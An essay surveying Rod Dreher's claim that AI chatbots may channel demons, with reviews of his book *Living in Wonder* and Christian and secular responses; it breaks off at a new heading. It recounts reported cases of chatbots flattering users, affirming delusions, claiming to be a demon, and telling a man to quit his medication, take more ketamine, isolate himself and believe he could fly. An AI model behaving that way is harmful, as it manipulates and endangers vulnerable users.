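# Responses to Rod Dreher's claim that AI may be a channel for demons

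## What Dreher claims about AI and demons

Rod Dreher is an American conservative writer who lives in Budapest and publishes a near-daily newsletter on Substack. He grew up in a Methodist family in Louisiana, became a Catholic in 1993 and joined the Eastern Orthodox Church in 2006 (Deseret News, 2024). Most readers know him for *The Benedict Option* (2017), which urged Christians to build closer communities within a secular society. Since 2023 he has also argued that AI chatbots may put their users in touch with demons. In Christian teaching, demons are fallen angels, intelligent beings without bodies who deceive and tempt people, and Dreher believes they are real.

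A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to compute which words are likely to come next in a passage. The chatbot replies by using this program to continue the conversation so far.

### The book behind the claim

Dreher developed the claim while working on *Living in Wonder* (Zondervan, October 2024), and it rests mostly on the book's thesis. The thesis starts from "disenchantment", a word he takes from the sociologist Max Weber. In December 2024, he told Lincoln Brown of the website PJ Media that disenchantment means "the sense of the spiritual has gone out of the world". He added that disenchanted people may well still believe in God, but they know him as a set of concepts and moral rules and no longer perceive him in daily life. In *Rod Dreher*, an October 2024 interview in the National Catholic Register, he described the last five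 hundred years of Western history as one long process of disenchantment.

His remedy is re-enchantment, by which he means learning to perceive a spiritual reality that he believes is already there. He dislikes the word because it makes people think of fairy dust. He said on Beeson Divinity School's *Beeson Podcast, Episode #707 Rod Dreher* that there is no formula, that God appears when he chooses, and that people can only make themselves ready. Christianity Today (2024) summarized this preparation as putting away the phone, reciting the Jesus Prayer (a one-sentence Orthodox prayer) hundreds of times, and looking for beauty. Dreher's own faith began with beauty, when he walked into Chartres Cathedral at seventeen.

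Dreher's book about prayer has chapters called "The Dark Enchantment of the Occult" and "Aliens and the Sacred Machine" partly because he uses demons as evidence against materialism, the view that matter is all there is. West (2026), in *Living in Wonder*, a summary for the site Books At a Glance, reports the opening chapter's argument that if demonic beings exist, materialism must be false. Dreher also intends a warning. He thinks that people cannot live without a sense of the transcendent and will take a counterfeit if the churches fail to offer the real thing. In *American Demons*, the journalist Oppenheimer (2024) asked him for a short pitch, and Dreher named the occult, psychedelic drugs and technology as the dangerous counterfeits.

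In Dreher's account, UFOs connect the occult with the technology industry. He told the National Catholic Register that he did not take them seriously until about 2023, when a Catholic journalist persuaded him to read about them. He found that senior people in the US military and in Silicon Valley accepted UFOs as real, though few of them thought the beings came from other planets, and they spoke instead of other dimensions. Conversations with exorcists and former occultists convinced Dreher that the beings are "demons, or at least demon-adjacent" and part of a long plan to deceive the planet. One of the chapter's authorities, according to Religion News Service's *Rod Dreher's 'Living in Wonder' is a cry for mystery*, is the Orthodox priest Seraphim Rose, whose warnings about UFOs Dreher had laughed at when he first read them in 2006.

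AI fits easily into this picture because, by Dreher's account, many in the AI industry already believe in non-human intelligences. He also gives much space to a convert and former occultist he calls Jonah. In a passage that First Things' *Ready for Weirdness* quotes, Jonah argues that if people erase the distinction between men and women, other boundaries will disappear too, including the one between human beings and technology.

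### The argument in steps

Dreher makes his case about AI in pieces, across interviews and newsletter posts. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. Intelligences without bodies exist, and some of them are hostile. Dreher writes of "discarnate beings—fallen angels—who are vastly more intelligent than mortals". Worth (2026), in *Rod Dreher's Demons*, a profile for The Atlantic, quoted the line, and Dreher confirmed it in his Substack reply, *The Atlantic Profiles Your Working Boy*.
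2. These beings seek contact, and people can let them in. Dreher told Beeson Divinity School what exorcists had taught him about the occult: "if you call on the demonic they will come without fail".
3. They can use physical means. On the same podcast he said that Christians of the first thousand years or more believed that "matter and spirit interpenetrated". He told Lincoln Brown that psychedelics, which are physical substances, can leave mind and soul "porous to some really dark entities".
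4. A chatbot invites people to consult an intelligence that they cannot see. Dreher's phrase for such systems, which First Things' *Demons and ChatGPT* quotes, is "high-tech Ouija boards".

Dreher therefore concludes that AI may be a channel through which demons reach people, though he hedges this conclusion. In June 2025 he compared AI to the severed head in C. S. Lewis's novel *That Hideous Strength*. The characters take the head for an oracle, but it is really a portal for demons. Dreher added that AI might be such a thing "at least in part". *Are there really demons in the machine?* (Andrew Brown, 2025) quotes the passage.

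A reader who does not believe in bodiless intelligences has no reason to go past the first step of Dreher's argument, and Dreher does not expect to persuade that reader with evidence. "We are not talking here about science," he told Oppenheimer. For Christians who do believe in demons, the argument's weak points come later. Dreher's remarks about physical means mostly concern other things, such as God's presence in creation or drugs that act on a person's own brain. Older Christian writers come closer to supporting his claim. Patheos' *Are Demons Using AI?*, an essay by the theologian Anthony Costello, cites Minucius Felix, an early Christian author who held that demons lurk beneath consecrated statues and produce false oracles, although pagans put those statues up for worship.

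That difference also matters for the exorcists' warning, which concerns people who call on demons. Most people who open a chatbot want help with something like an email. For a believer, the argument seems to depend on whether typing a question into a machine counts as calling on anyone, and the four premises don't settle that. The premises also show at most that demons could act through AI. Someone could accept all four and still hold that no demon has ever used a chatbot, so Dreher needs actual cases to show that it happens.

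Christians use the word "discernment" for testing whether an apparent spiritual experience is true or deceptive. Seen & Unseen, a Christian magazine, gives the example of the desert monk Antony, who judged visions by their effects. He took humility, peace and clarity as signs of a true vision, and pride and confusion as signs of a demonic one. Dreher told Oppenheimer that he tries to apply such principles. He left people out of the book when he doubted their stories, and he relied heavily on introductions from friends, but in the end, he said, "I had to make a guess". He also said that his own rule is to be cautious, because accepting a false spiritual experience is riskier than rejecting a true one. If a chatbot produced text saying it was a demon, anyone who applied that rule would be slow to believe it.

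### The boy and the chatbot

RealClearReligion's *Is AI Demonic?* describes a 2023 post in which Dreher looked into a YouTube video about a father whose son had been talking to a chatbot. The boy asked the chatbot whether it was a disembodied spirit. After some back and forth, it answered that it was a demon and that its father was Satan, and assured him that it was a nice demon.

John Daniel Davidson, another conservative author, has a very similar story in *Pagan America* (2024), which Patheos summarizes. In Davidson's telling, the boy was thirteen and was playing with a chatbot that imitated celebrities. It wrote that no human had created it and that its father was a "fallen angel" and "Satan". It also claimed to be thousands of years old and to enjoy speaking with people through AI because it had no body. It promised not to lie to the boy, torture him or kill him, and pressed him for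 information about himself. Every sentence ended with a smiley face.

The two accounts probably describe the same case, since both have a father and a son, a chatbot that names Satan as its parent, and a promise of good behavior. The overlap is not proof, but it is reason enough not to count them as independent incidents.

What the boy typed matters more, but little is known about it, as Patheos acknowledges. In the version Dreher discussed, the boy brought up disembodied spirits, so the idea was already in the conversation when the chatbot "confessed". In Davidson's version, the product was designed to play characters. Given how language models work, either circumstance would make a demonic persona a fairly natural continuation of the text. Without a full transcript, though, nobody can say whether the boy led the chatbot to its answer by small steps or whether the answer came more or less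 unprompted.

A better-documented conversation from the same year shows why the prompts matter. Kevin Roose, a reporter for The New York Times, spent two hours with a Microsoft chatbot that called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and produced lines about wanting to be alive. In *Hell Is Empty and All the Bots Are Here*, an excerpt from his book, Davidson (2024) senses "a lurking malevolence" in the exchange and suggests that AI could be a portal for "a mind, or something like a mind". But Roose had asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", and he knew that he was pushing it. Patheos reports that Roose attributed the conversation to "earthly, computational forces" and thought that his questions might have set up the unhinged replies.

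### Ouija boards and Paul Kingsnorth

A Ouija board has the letters of the alphabet on it. Players rest their fingers on a movable pointer, ask a question, and read the answer from the letters where the pointer stops. None of them feels that they are composing the message, so they credit it to a spirit. Dreher's comparison of chatbots to Ouija boards is accurate in one respect, because a chatbot user also asks a question and gets a fluent answer from no visible speaker.

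The comparison with a Ouija board is much weaker as evidence that a spirit is present. Psychologists attribute the pointer's movement to small motions that the players make without noticing, and a chatbot's words likewise have an ordinary source in the model and the user's prompts. Dreher would presumably reply that a spirit could still use an ordinary mechanism, as many Christians already believe about the board. The comparison is least exact about intention, because people who use a Ouija board, unlike most chatbot users, are generally trying to reach a spirit.

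Paul Kingsnorth uses the same image. He is an English novelist and essayist who went through Zen Buddhism and Wicca, a modern form of witchcraft, before he became an Orthodox Christian in rural Ireland. Christianity Today's *Paul Kingsnorth on the Dark Powers Behind AI* summarizes his view that the internet is a giant Ouija board and that people invoke AI more than they invent it. He set out his case in Kingsnorth (2023), *AI Demonic*, an essay for the Christian magazine Touchstone. He also gives a reason for the step about physical means, which Dreher's own remarks support least. In a passage that Mere Orthodoxy quotes, he says that anyone who believes in a demonic realm bent on drawing people away from God should expect it to "manifest through technology", because nothing else gets people's attention so well.

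Dreher draws directly on Kingsnorth. Early in 2023 he traveled to County Galway to interview Kingsnorth for the book, and he published the conversation as *The Paul Kingsnorth Interview, Part I*. Much of it concerns nature, the Reformation and the appeal of Orthodoxy. In it, Dreher also linked machines to disenchantment, suggesting that the more control people gain over the natural world, the less mysterious and enchanted it is to them, and Kingsnorth agreed. Davidson also takes from Kingsnorth the idea that the world's networked computers may form a body that a demon could animate. The three men often appear together as proponents of the demonic reading of AI, but because Dreher and Davidson both draw on Kingsnorth, their agreement adds less weight than it might seem to.

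### Three different claims

People who argue with Dreher are often answering different claims, and it helps to give each one a name.

The literal claim is that demons act or speak through AI systems. Dreher considers this a real possibility. In his 2026 reply to The Atlantic, he wrote that AI "could be" a vector for literal demons, using "could be" twice. An account of how chatbots produce text is directly relevant to this claim because it can explain strange replies without any spirit. Neither that account nor any other evidence could rule out a spirit that leaves no trace.

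On the user-centred account, any demons involved act on the person using the AI and need not be in the machine. A First Things essay bases this view on Augustine, the church father, who wrote about ancient diviners reading the entrails of animals and the flight of birds. In his view, the signs meant nothing, but the diviner's hidden vices led him to mistake a coincidence for a revelation, and demons encouraged the mistake. Proving that ChatGPT is only statistics would not refute this account, because the essay itself calls ChatGPT a "statistical pattern-completion engine". But the account makes AI much less special, because if demons can exploit birds in flight, they can exploit anything that a curious person stares at for long enough. Some of Dreher's remarks also fit this view. He told Oppenheimer that evil spirits fasten on wounds in a person's psyche and make them worse, though he added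 that he thinks mental illness is rarely demonic in origin.

The figurative claim is that people will treat AI as a god or a demon whether or not any spirit is involved. In *Living in Wonder*, Dreher writes that if AI becomes sentient, or imitates sentience well enough, "we will treat AI entities like gods", a sentence that the Publishers Weekly review singles out as hyperbole. An atheist could accept this claim, because it is a prediction about human behavior that can be checked against how people come to treat their chatbots. Dreher's broadest worry about AI does not depend on demons either. He told Oppenheimer that the most dangerous thing facing humanity is "the surrender of our humanity to technology ...". His example was the Holocaust, in which one of the most technologically advanced nations on earth used its science for mass murder.

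## Reviews of "Living in Wonder", 2024 to 2025

Most reviewers liked *Living in Wonder*, and many praised it without mentioning AI. In *Book review*, published in the Anglican weekly Church Times, Dowler (2025), the Dean of Chichester, called it perhaps Dreher's most compelling work so far. The review discusses beauty and prayer but not demons, UFOs or AI. *A spiritual coming out*, in The Critic, also omits all three, though its reviewer liked the book enough to tell a stranger on a train to buy it. The Federalist's *The West Needs To Rediscover Religion And Enchantment* (2025) comes a little closer to the subject of AI, crediting Dreher with an open mind about why people turn to space aliens or to transhumanism, the hope of transcending human nature through technology.

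Reviewers who praised the book in this way didn't necessarily agree that demons may use AI. Only about half of the reviewers mentioned AI, usually in a sentence or two, and none of them tested the claim. They wrote much more about the chapters on UFOs and the occult.

### Brad East on evidence

The most useful criticism came from Brad East, a theologian at Abilene Christian University who believes in demons. He reviewed the book for the evangelical magazine Christianity Today in *Make Christianity Spooky Again* (2024), where he described two ways of believing that the whole world points to God. A Christian can treat the belief as a way of looking at ordinary life and look for God at Walmart or the auto shop, or can "bite the bullet" and hold that angels still intervene, demons still possess people and God still heals by miracle.

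Dreher wants both, and East agreed with him. East had no difficulty believing the book's miracle stories and didn't see why any Christian should. Borrowing from Pascal, he asked where the difficulty lies if the gospel is true. But he added that this "doesn't mean everything Dreher reports actually happened, only that it's possible".

East also thought that UFOs belonged in the book. He placed Dreher alongside scholars such as Diana Pasulka and Jeffrey Kripal, who refuse to dismiss the paranormal in advance. But he objected to Dreher's handling of aliens, the government and Silicon Valley, where he thought Dreher "begins to lose his moorings". He found Dreher too confident on these subjects, too deferential to insiders, and too quick to offer detailed theories about what "they" are up to. East recommended the example of the apostle Thomas, who would not believe that Jesus had risen until he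 could see and touch the wounds. He wrote that with aliens, though not with angels, "it is a virtue to doubt first and then verify".

People who believe in demons can also make this objection, because whether demons exist is a separate question from whether one caused a particular event. A homeowner who knows that burglars exist still needs a reason to think that a burglar, rather than the wind, broke the kitchen window. Believers can consider a demonic explanation that a materialist would rule out, but their belief doesn't show that it is a better explanation than fraud, a mistake or a story exaggerated in retelling. An insider's testimony is weak evidence if no outsider can check it.

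Dreher could answer that East's distinction between aliens and angels assumes what is in dispute, because Dreher thinks the aliens are fallen angels, which Christians already have reasons to believe in. But that identification itself needs evidence. Even if the Bible persuades a Christian that demons deceive people, he can't learn from it what a pilot saw on a given night. Dreher's own rule of caution about spiritual experiences is close to East's, so the two men seem to disagree mainly about whether Dreher followed it.

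East never mentioned AI. His objection would apply fairly easily to Dreher's account of what people in the AI industry believe, which also depends on insiders, but East didn't make that argument. He otherwise admired the book. He was glad to find sex and politics mostly missing, though he thought it read at times like a tract for Eastern Orthodoxy. He ended by suggesting that readers try Dreher's advice, go to the woods with a Bible and ask God for a sign.

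### Other Christians who wanted better evidence

A review for The Gospel Coalition, a network of Reformed evangelicals, gives the best example of insider testimony about AI. In the book, Dreher repeats a Google whistleblower's account that the company's AI program had become conscious and that its engineers had taken part in a ritual committing it to Thoth, an ancient Egyptian god. The reviewer found such accounts "intriguing but anecdotal". (The blogger who wrote Proto-Protestantism's *Realms of Enchantment and Mystery* (2024) gives the reviewer's surname as Darville, and disagreed with both Darville and Dreher.)

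The Thoth story matters to Dreher's case because engineers who dedicate a program to a god, unlike ordinary chatbot users, are arguably calling on a spirit. But even if they performed such a ritual, it wouldn't show that anything answered them.

Darville's harsher phrase, "conspiratorial and bizarre", was about the occult. Dreher quotes an exorcist who says that the media, big corporations, politicians and the government support the occult. Katelyn Beaty, who reviewed the book for Religion News Service, objected to the same quotation but didn't discuss AI.

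*Rod Dreher Examines Our Need for Wonder and Works* (2024), a review from the Catholic media ministry Word on Fire, does include AI in a similar complaint. The reviewer wrote that frank talk of the occult and aliens, and "deeper looks into the minds behind AI", can read like conspiracy theories. They accepted that powerful demonic forces exist, and admitted to putting the UFO chapter aside one evening to finish it in daylight, but thought readers who care about evidence would appreciate a deeper bibliography.

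*Living in Wonder Enchants the Heart but Leaves the Mind Confused*, by the culture critic Joseph Holmes, appeared in Religion & Liberty Online, published by the Acton Institute, a think tank concerned with religion and free markets. Holmes complained that Dreher says people need both analytical and intuitive thinking but never explains when to demand evidence and when to trust a feeling. Dreher argues that the modern West has let the analytical left side of the brain rule over the intuitive right side, a contrast he takes from Iain McGilchrist, who writes about neuroscience. One of Holmes's examples of a left-brain question is "What's the evidence that AI is a demon?"

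Holmes had two further reasons for wanting such a rule. Intuition leads people to different conclusions, and witches and astrologers rely on it too. The Bible also contains a test that looks rather left-brained, since God told the Israelites to judge a prophet by whether his predictions came true. Holmes had watched loved ones die after others claimed that God would heal them, and he now describes his approach as "trust but verify". He also noted that Dreher gives no example of analysis overturning one of his own intuitions. That seems a fair criticism of the book. Dreher did reject some people's stories, as he told Oppenheimer, but he left them out, so readers can't see how he decided. Holmes didn't discuss the evidence about AI any further.

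In Less of Theory's *The Old Magic is Still About*, a Catholic reviewer counted AI and virtual reality among the book's false enchantments and admired Dreher's "virtuous balance" between gullibility and excessive skepticism. East read the same chapters and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Neither reviewer went through Dreher's cases one by one, which someone would have to do to settle the disagreement.

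The bigger objection for several Protestants was to Dreher's treatment of the Reformation. Cotnoir (2024), in *Navigating Reenchantment*, an essay for Mere Orthodoxy, begins with a diagram from a Bible college class. It had God or the gods at the top, human beings at the bottom, and in between a tier of spirits that every culture except the modern West had filled. Cotnoir realized from the diagram that his own view of reality had gaps, which made him a sympathetic reader. The excerpt in RealClearReligion, *Navigating Reenchantment* (2024), presents the book as the capstone of a trilogy on Christian life in a post-Christian world. On Goodreads, Cotnoir called the book very good but "unnecessarily abrasive towards Protestants and the Reformation". Darville agreed with the criticism about Protestants, and cited Martin Luther's prayer life as proof that they can be enchanted too.

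### Catholics who took the AI passages seriously

Sandra Miesel, a medievalist, gave one of the fullest accounts of how AI fits into the book. She had followed Dreher's drafts online and even offered an opinion on the cover, so she was not a detached reader. In her Catholic World Report review, *Rediscovering the Enchanted Universe*, she explained Dreher's idea that spirits posing as aliens or as bodiless higher beings "could use information technology to spread a new religion of Anti-Christ". In this account, the danger would be greater if arrogant people in the technology industry summoned the spirits. She also relayed worries that don't involve spirits, such as people preferring AI companions to human ones.

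Miesel expected the UFO speculation to cause the most controversy, and she expressed some doubt herself by asking how many UFOs are really unexplained. In a reply to a reader below her review, she recalled an evangelical speaker who, at a 1990 conference, had already presented the idea that UFOs are demonic.

Sebastian Morello went further in defending Dreher. In his review for The European Conservative, *A Christian Call to Re-Enchant the World*, he admitted that he had been ready to dismiss the UFO chapter as "too much crackpottery". He changed his mind because, in his view, every great religious tradition teaches that evil spirits interfere in human life, and he saw no reason why a believer should not consider recent events in that light. He also summarized Kingsnorth's view of AI and said that Dreher speculates in the same direction. Morello is a contributing editor of the magazine, and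 Dreher writes for it.

Morello's reasoning gives a believer grounds to consider a demonic explanation. East had already granted that, and his question about evidence arises only after it is granted. Morello's own criticism was theological. Dreher writes that a priest who blesses water makes it more fully what it already is, a carrier of God's grace. Morello replied that the world is fallen and that grace has to enter it from outside. He thought Dreher's view made Christianity look like a stronger form of paganism, even though Dreher calls paganism demonic, and was "left guessing" which Dreher meant.

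Two other favorable reviews have less to do with AI. *Rod Dreher's solution to our spiritual and theological crisis* (The Catholic Herald, 2024) notes that journalists had taken more interest in the chapter on the demonic than in any other. It calls the chapter's material "carefully and competently presented" but gives no example and does not discuss AI. The First Things reviewer left open whether there are "literal demons messing with us" or whether the demonic emerges from a decaying culture. That review brings up AI only through the idea that people and machines are not essentially different.

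### Outside the churches

Large secular newspapers seem to have mostly ignored the book. The main exception is a New York Times column, *Is the World Ready for a Religious Comeback?* (Douthat, 2024), which covers it with two other religious books. Douthat, a Catholic, found Dreher's the most fun of the three and described it partly as a collection of "anecdata", meaning anecdotes that serve as data. He predicted that secular intellectuals, who may tolerate a God of philosophers or physicists, would find a God of exorcists and miracle workers "just a bit too disreputable" and stop reading.

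The book trade's magazines partly support him. Kirkus Reviews was scornful about demons and UFOs, disliked the "flashes of rightist thought", and never mentioned AI. Publishers Weekly was milder in its August 2024 review, which ran before the book's publication, but thought Dreher struggled to tie together UFOs, AI and exorcisms. It also called a line about AI hyperbole, but that line makes only the figurative claim, so the criticism doesn't address the literal one.

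The Spectator's *We need to learn to pray again* (2024) opens in London with the reviewer asking a young colleague, Angus Colwell, what he made of the book. "I'm so sick of demons," Colwell said. The exchange delighted the reviewer because it showed how normal such talk had become among conservatives. Colwell was complaining about a fashion and offered no argument against demons or against AI as their channel.

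The Spectator's reviewer liked the book and wrote about smartphones instead of AI, arguing that endless scrolling destroys the concentration needed for prayer. If the devil is real, the reviewer reasoned, he has benefited greatly from the phone, like a killer in an old thriller who cuts the telephone line before entering the house. This account is user-centred because it explains the harm without a spirit inside the phone.

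Daniel Oppenheimer, a secular liberal who has read nearly all of Dreher's books, interviewed him by email for the magazine Arc. Oppenheimer told readers that he sees Dreher as in touch with something in the culture that a secular liberal will always miss, but also as "a hot mess" who keeps finding a new idol, losing faith in it and starting again. Oppenheimer doesn't believe in dark spirits, and he pressed Dreher on how he chose between witnesses, some of whom sounded "deeply unstable".

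Dreher replied with a story about a kind, highly educated friend who believed that God told him what to do every day. Dreher came to think the friend was just following his own desires. He also recalled being certain in 2003 that the Iraq War was just, which he now attributes to a wish for revenge after September 11. Both are good examples of the self-doubt that Holmes found lacking in the book. But when Oppenheimer asked about a recent encounter with spirits, Dreher described an exorcist in Chicago who prayed over him for twenty minutes. He felt nothing at the time, but woke the next morning free of a depression that had lasted for years. He took this as evidence that dark spirits had been tormenting him. Oppenheimer wondered whether it was a real encounter with the divine or a "cheap epiphany", and left the question open.

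Oppenheimer also asked what Dreher would conclude if America in 2054 looked much as it does now, or a little better. Dreher said he would be glad to have been too alarmist but didn't expect it. In the same answer, he named surrender to AI as humanity's greatest danger. Oppenheimer had not asked about AI, and the two never discussed whether demons use it.

### John Beckett's objection

John Beckett is a pagan who believes in many gods and spirits, so he doesn't object to the supernatural itself. In his Patheos review, *Rod Dreher, Re-enchantment, and Bad Metaphysics*, he describes *Living in Wonder* as three books in one. He thinks the first two, a history of disenchantment and advice on prayer and beauty, are very good, and estimates that they make up about 80 percent of the whole. He calls the third, on the occult, dangerous.

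Dreher writes there that people who look for enchantment outside a Christian path "will inevitably be drawn into the demonic", and that everyone must take a side. Beckett feared that this would lead to a new Satanic Panic, like the American scare of the 1980s in which people accused their neighbors of satanic abuse. He accepted that the people in Dreher's stories had the experiences they describe, but he disputed Dreher's interpretation of them.

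His main evidence is the work of the anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann, who studied British witches and later evangelical churches. She found that similar techniques of prayer and attention worked for both groups. Beckett concluded that either God allows the devil to imitate him perfectly, or other gods exist and are much like the Christian one. The techniques could also work on the human mind whether or not anyone is listening, and Beckett notes that Luhrmann wrote her book on witches from an atheist standpoint. Dreher would probably accept something like the first option, since he opens his occult chapter with Hamlet's line about the devil's "pleasing shape". If so, a good feeling during prayer can't show whom it comes from, and Dreher has to rely on church teaching, which Beckett doesn't accept.

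Beckett did not discuss AI, and his worry was about what Christians might do to people of other religions.

| Reviewer or outlet | Standpoint | Verdict on the book | Discusses AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| East, Christianity Today | Evangelical | Favorable, but wants more doubt about aliens and Silicon Valley | No |
| Darville, The Gospel Coalition | Reformed evangelical | Mixed | Yes, the Thoth story |
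| Holmes, Religion & Liberty Online | Christian | Mixed | Briefly, as an example |
| Miesel, Catholic World Report | Catholic | Favorable | Yes |
| Morello, The European Conservative | Catholic | Favorable, with theological doubts | Yes |
| The Catholic Herald | Catholic | Very favorable | No |
| Publishers Weekly | Book trade | Mixed | Briefly |
| Kirkus Reviews | Book trade | Unfavorable | No |
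| The Spectator | Conservative magazine | Favorable | No, smartphones instead |
| Oppenheimer, Arc | Secular liberal | Interested but unconvinced | Only Dreher raises it |
| Beckett, Patheos | Pagan | Likes most of it, calls one strand dangerous | No |

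## Christian and secular responses to the claim, 2024 to 2025

In June 2025, the argument about AI and demons moved from book reviews to the news. On June 13, technology reporter Kashmir Hill published *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (The New York Times, 2025). She described people whose conversations with ChatGPT had led them to lose touch with reality, some of whom believed it had connected them with other beings. Within a week, Dreher had responded on his Substack and the Church Times had replied to him.

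### What Hill reported

Andrew Brown, who writes the Church Times column on the press, retold the story of Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan who had been using ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. After a bad breakup, Torres asked it whether people live in a simulation, as in *The Matrix*. The chatbot went along with the idea and told him that he was waking up. When he asked how to get out, it told him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine and have little to do with other people. He did so, and began to doubt it only when it told him that he could fly if he believed it completely enough. ChatGPT then said it had lied and suggested that he contact the media, but Torres still believed that he was corresponding with a sentient AI.

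Allyson, a lonely mother of two small children, spent hours a day communicating with what she felt were nonphysical entities. She came to see one, Kael, as her true partner in place of her husband. Within three months, the police had charged her with domestic assault and her husband was divorcing her. In Florida, Alexander Taylor fell in love with a ChatGPT persona called Juliet and believed that OpenAI had destroyed her. He provoked a confrontation with the police, who shot and killed him. His father wrote the obituary with ChatGPT, and told Hill that it was beautiful and had frightened him.

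Hill's report included a secular explanation. Longreads (2025) quotes her interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who asked what a person slowly going insane looks like to a corporation. "It looks like an additional monthly user," he said. On this view, the company profits from whatever keeps people talking, including delusions.

Brown had described the phenomenon in the Church Times a week earlier, in *AIs awaken 'demigods' (or so they say . . .)* (2025). The article reported that the moderator of a Reddit forum for AI enthusiasts had banned more than a hundred people whose chats had convinced them that they had "created a god or become a god".

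These cases are much better evidence than the 2023 video of the boy and the chatbot, because a reporter interviewed the people involved. They show that long conversations with ChatGPT can accompany real harm. They give less support to the literal claim about demons, because only Allyson, of the three, thought she was in touch with beings from elsewhere. Torres thought he had found a conscious machine, and Taylor mourned a persona.

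Dreher's post and Hill's report presumably describe the same woman, Allyson. In a passage that Brown's column introduces with the words "Dreher writes", a mother says she knows she sounds like a "nut job" but has a master's degree in social work and isn't crazy. That introduction makes her seem to be Dreher's own witness, but she is Allyson, and the "me" she is talking to is Hill. Information for Practice (2025), a news site hosted by New York University, reproduces the same sentences under the headline of Hill's article, which Dreher was presumably quoting.

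### The head in "That Hideous Strength"

Dreher responded to Hill's report by comparing AI to the talking head in C. S. Lewis's novel. Lewis's villains run the N.I.C.E., a scientific institute that aims to remake humanity. They have attached the head of a dead man, Alcasan, to machinery and take instructions from it. Some of them believe they have conquered death, but their leaders know that other beings are speaking through the head.

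Most chatbot users aren't calling on any spirit, which is a difficulty for Dreher's claim. The comparison with Lewis's novel helps him answer it. In the novel, the demons speak even though much of the staff thinks it is doing physiology. If demons can act as Lewis depicts, people could open a channel to them without meaning to.

The comparison between ChatGPT and the talking head in Lewis's novel fails because engineers built the chatbot to produce fluent replies, so its fluency isn't a sign that something else is present. A dead man's head can't talk, so its speech in the novel is such a sign. Lewis could also tell his readers what was behind the head, and nobody is in a position to do that for ChatGPT.

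Other Christians have drawn different lessons from the same book. Mind Matters (2025), a website on human and artificial intelligence, focused on Reverend Straik, the clergyman at the N.I.C.E. who proclaims that science will bring about the Kingdom of God on earth. The writer compares him to Christians who think they can "bend the arc of technology for good". This warning concerns the people who serve the Head, so it would hold even if no demon has ever spoken through a chatbot. *A Head with No Body, a Mind with No Soul*, an essay for Christian academics, recommends the novel as guidance on technology generally.

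### Augustine's diviners

Few of the responses that summer mentioned Dreher. One that did, *Is AI Demonic?*, opens with his claim as the latest surprise about AI, after its effects on work and university cheating. The excerpt on RealClearReligion jokingly retells the story of the boy's chatbot, with a "phew" when the demon turns out to be nice.

The First Things essay "Demons and ChatGPT" takes Dreher more seriously and reaches a different conclusion. It argues that ChatGPT has no mind, soul or intention, and that people go wrong because the industry has sold it to them as a better version of themselves. ChatGPT is very good at retrieving and recognizing patterns, but it "will never be able to make a judgment".

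The writer then compares ChatGPT users to Augustine's diviners, who read revelations into the flight of birds while demons encouraged them. In the writer's account, the model predicts what users expect, users supply the attention and interpretation, and the "spirit" they sense is their own appetite reflected in the reply. The writer argues that by trusting the model, they hand over their judgment to something that cannot judge. The writer also compares them to Pygmalion, the sculptor in Greek myth who fell in love with his own statue.

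The writer therefore places both the danger and the remedy in the user's attention, citing John Cassian, an early monastic author who held that steady attention is the first defense against temptation. The writer advises Christians to treat AI as a tool they have no duty to trust.

Torres's story fits this account fairly well. He brought up the idea of a simulation, and the chatbot expanded on it. He was already taking ketamine when the chatbot told him to take more. Its promise that he could fly is harder to read as a reflection of his own wishes, and he began to doubt at that point.

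The writer says "in any given case, it is impossible to say" whether demons are behind the AI, but ends the essay by calling the user's willingness to go along with the delusion "the only real threat". These statements are consistent only if demons can do nothing without the user's cooperation. The writer seems to believe this, and cites Augustine's view that demons study people's weaknesses but never force them to sin.

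Dreher could agree about cooperation and still think the essay underrates the danger. In the essay's account, Augustine's demons can only use whatever the birds happen to do. A demon that could choose a chatbot's words could fit each message to its reader. Not all early Christian writers thought the signs were empty. Minucius Felix, whom Anthony Costello quotes at length on Patheos, says that demons sometimes "control the flights of birds" and move the fibers of the entrails. A Christian can therefore find ancient support for both the literal claim and the First Things view, and has to choose between them on other grounds.

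The essay's weakest step is its first, the claim that a machine could never judge. The writer gives no argument for it, and the rest of the essay doesn't need one. A system could reason very well about tax law and still be a bad guide to whether its user has a cosmic destiny. If anything, a more capable system makes the essay's advice harder to follow, because people have good reason to trust something that is usually right.

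### Does it matter whether the demons are real?

Brown admitted that the "quality of malevolence" in Torres's story makes it easy to blame some bodiless person. He then asked whether it matters if demons are really in the machines, and whether the question even makes sense.

Brown responded that the idea can be useful in some contexts. People who already believe that the world is full of supernatural beings could recognize that some of those beings are malevolent deceivers. His main concern was flattery. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, and Brown wrote that anyone who talks to them becomes "a little Stalin", who never hears anything unwelcome. He thought the idea of demons was a worthwhile reminder of this danger, even if no evil intelligence is behind the flattery.

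Brown also explained that the belief comes easily because people evolved to look for purpose in whatever they interact with, and training has made the machines responsive to their users' cues. This explains the feeling of a presence whether or not there is one, so the feeling is weak evidence.

It is less clear whether the warning would work. If someone had told Allyson that Kael was a demon, she might have stopped talking to it. Or she might have taken this as confirmation that Kael existed, and ended up afraid of a being she had loved. Brown gave no example of anyone the idea had helped.

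Gabrielle Thomas, who teaches early Christianity at Emory University, made a similar practical use of the tradition in *Are AI chatbots actually demons in disguise?*, without naming Dreher. She explains that early Christian authors saw demons mainly as makers of illusions. The monk Evagrius warned that demons plant ideas which a person mistakes for his own. Thomas sees a likeness in chatbots that produce confident falsehoods or tempt writers to pass off a chatbot's work as their own. But she adds that chatbots' illusions are "not necessarily demonic in themselves", and recommends fasting from chatbots and checking what they produce.

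A philosopher who had taught a seminar on angels and AI treated the claim more metaphorically. Cultured Opinion's *demonic possession and artificial intelligence*, which Anglican Ink (2025) republished that September, starts from Thomas Aquinas's view that angels and demons can reach people either by moving matter to create an appearance everyone can see or by working on one person's imagination. The philosopher finds the second more disturbing because the victim's actions are then both his own and not his own. He argues that people similarly lose control of their thinking when machine-generated text fills the places where they used to learn from each other.

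But the essay replaces the demon with a "faux-intelligence" made of poorly digested human thoughts. The philosopher says he doesn't find a world of constant spiritual warfare plausible, and that one might call the technology demonic "in a poetical mood". Dreher means more than this, but someone who shares none of his beliefs could accept the philosopher's complaint.

### Christians who left room for a literal demon

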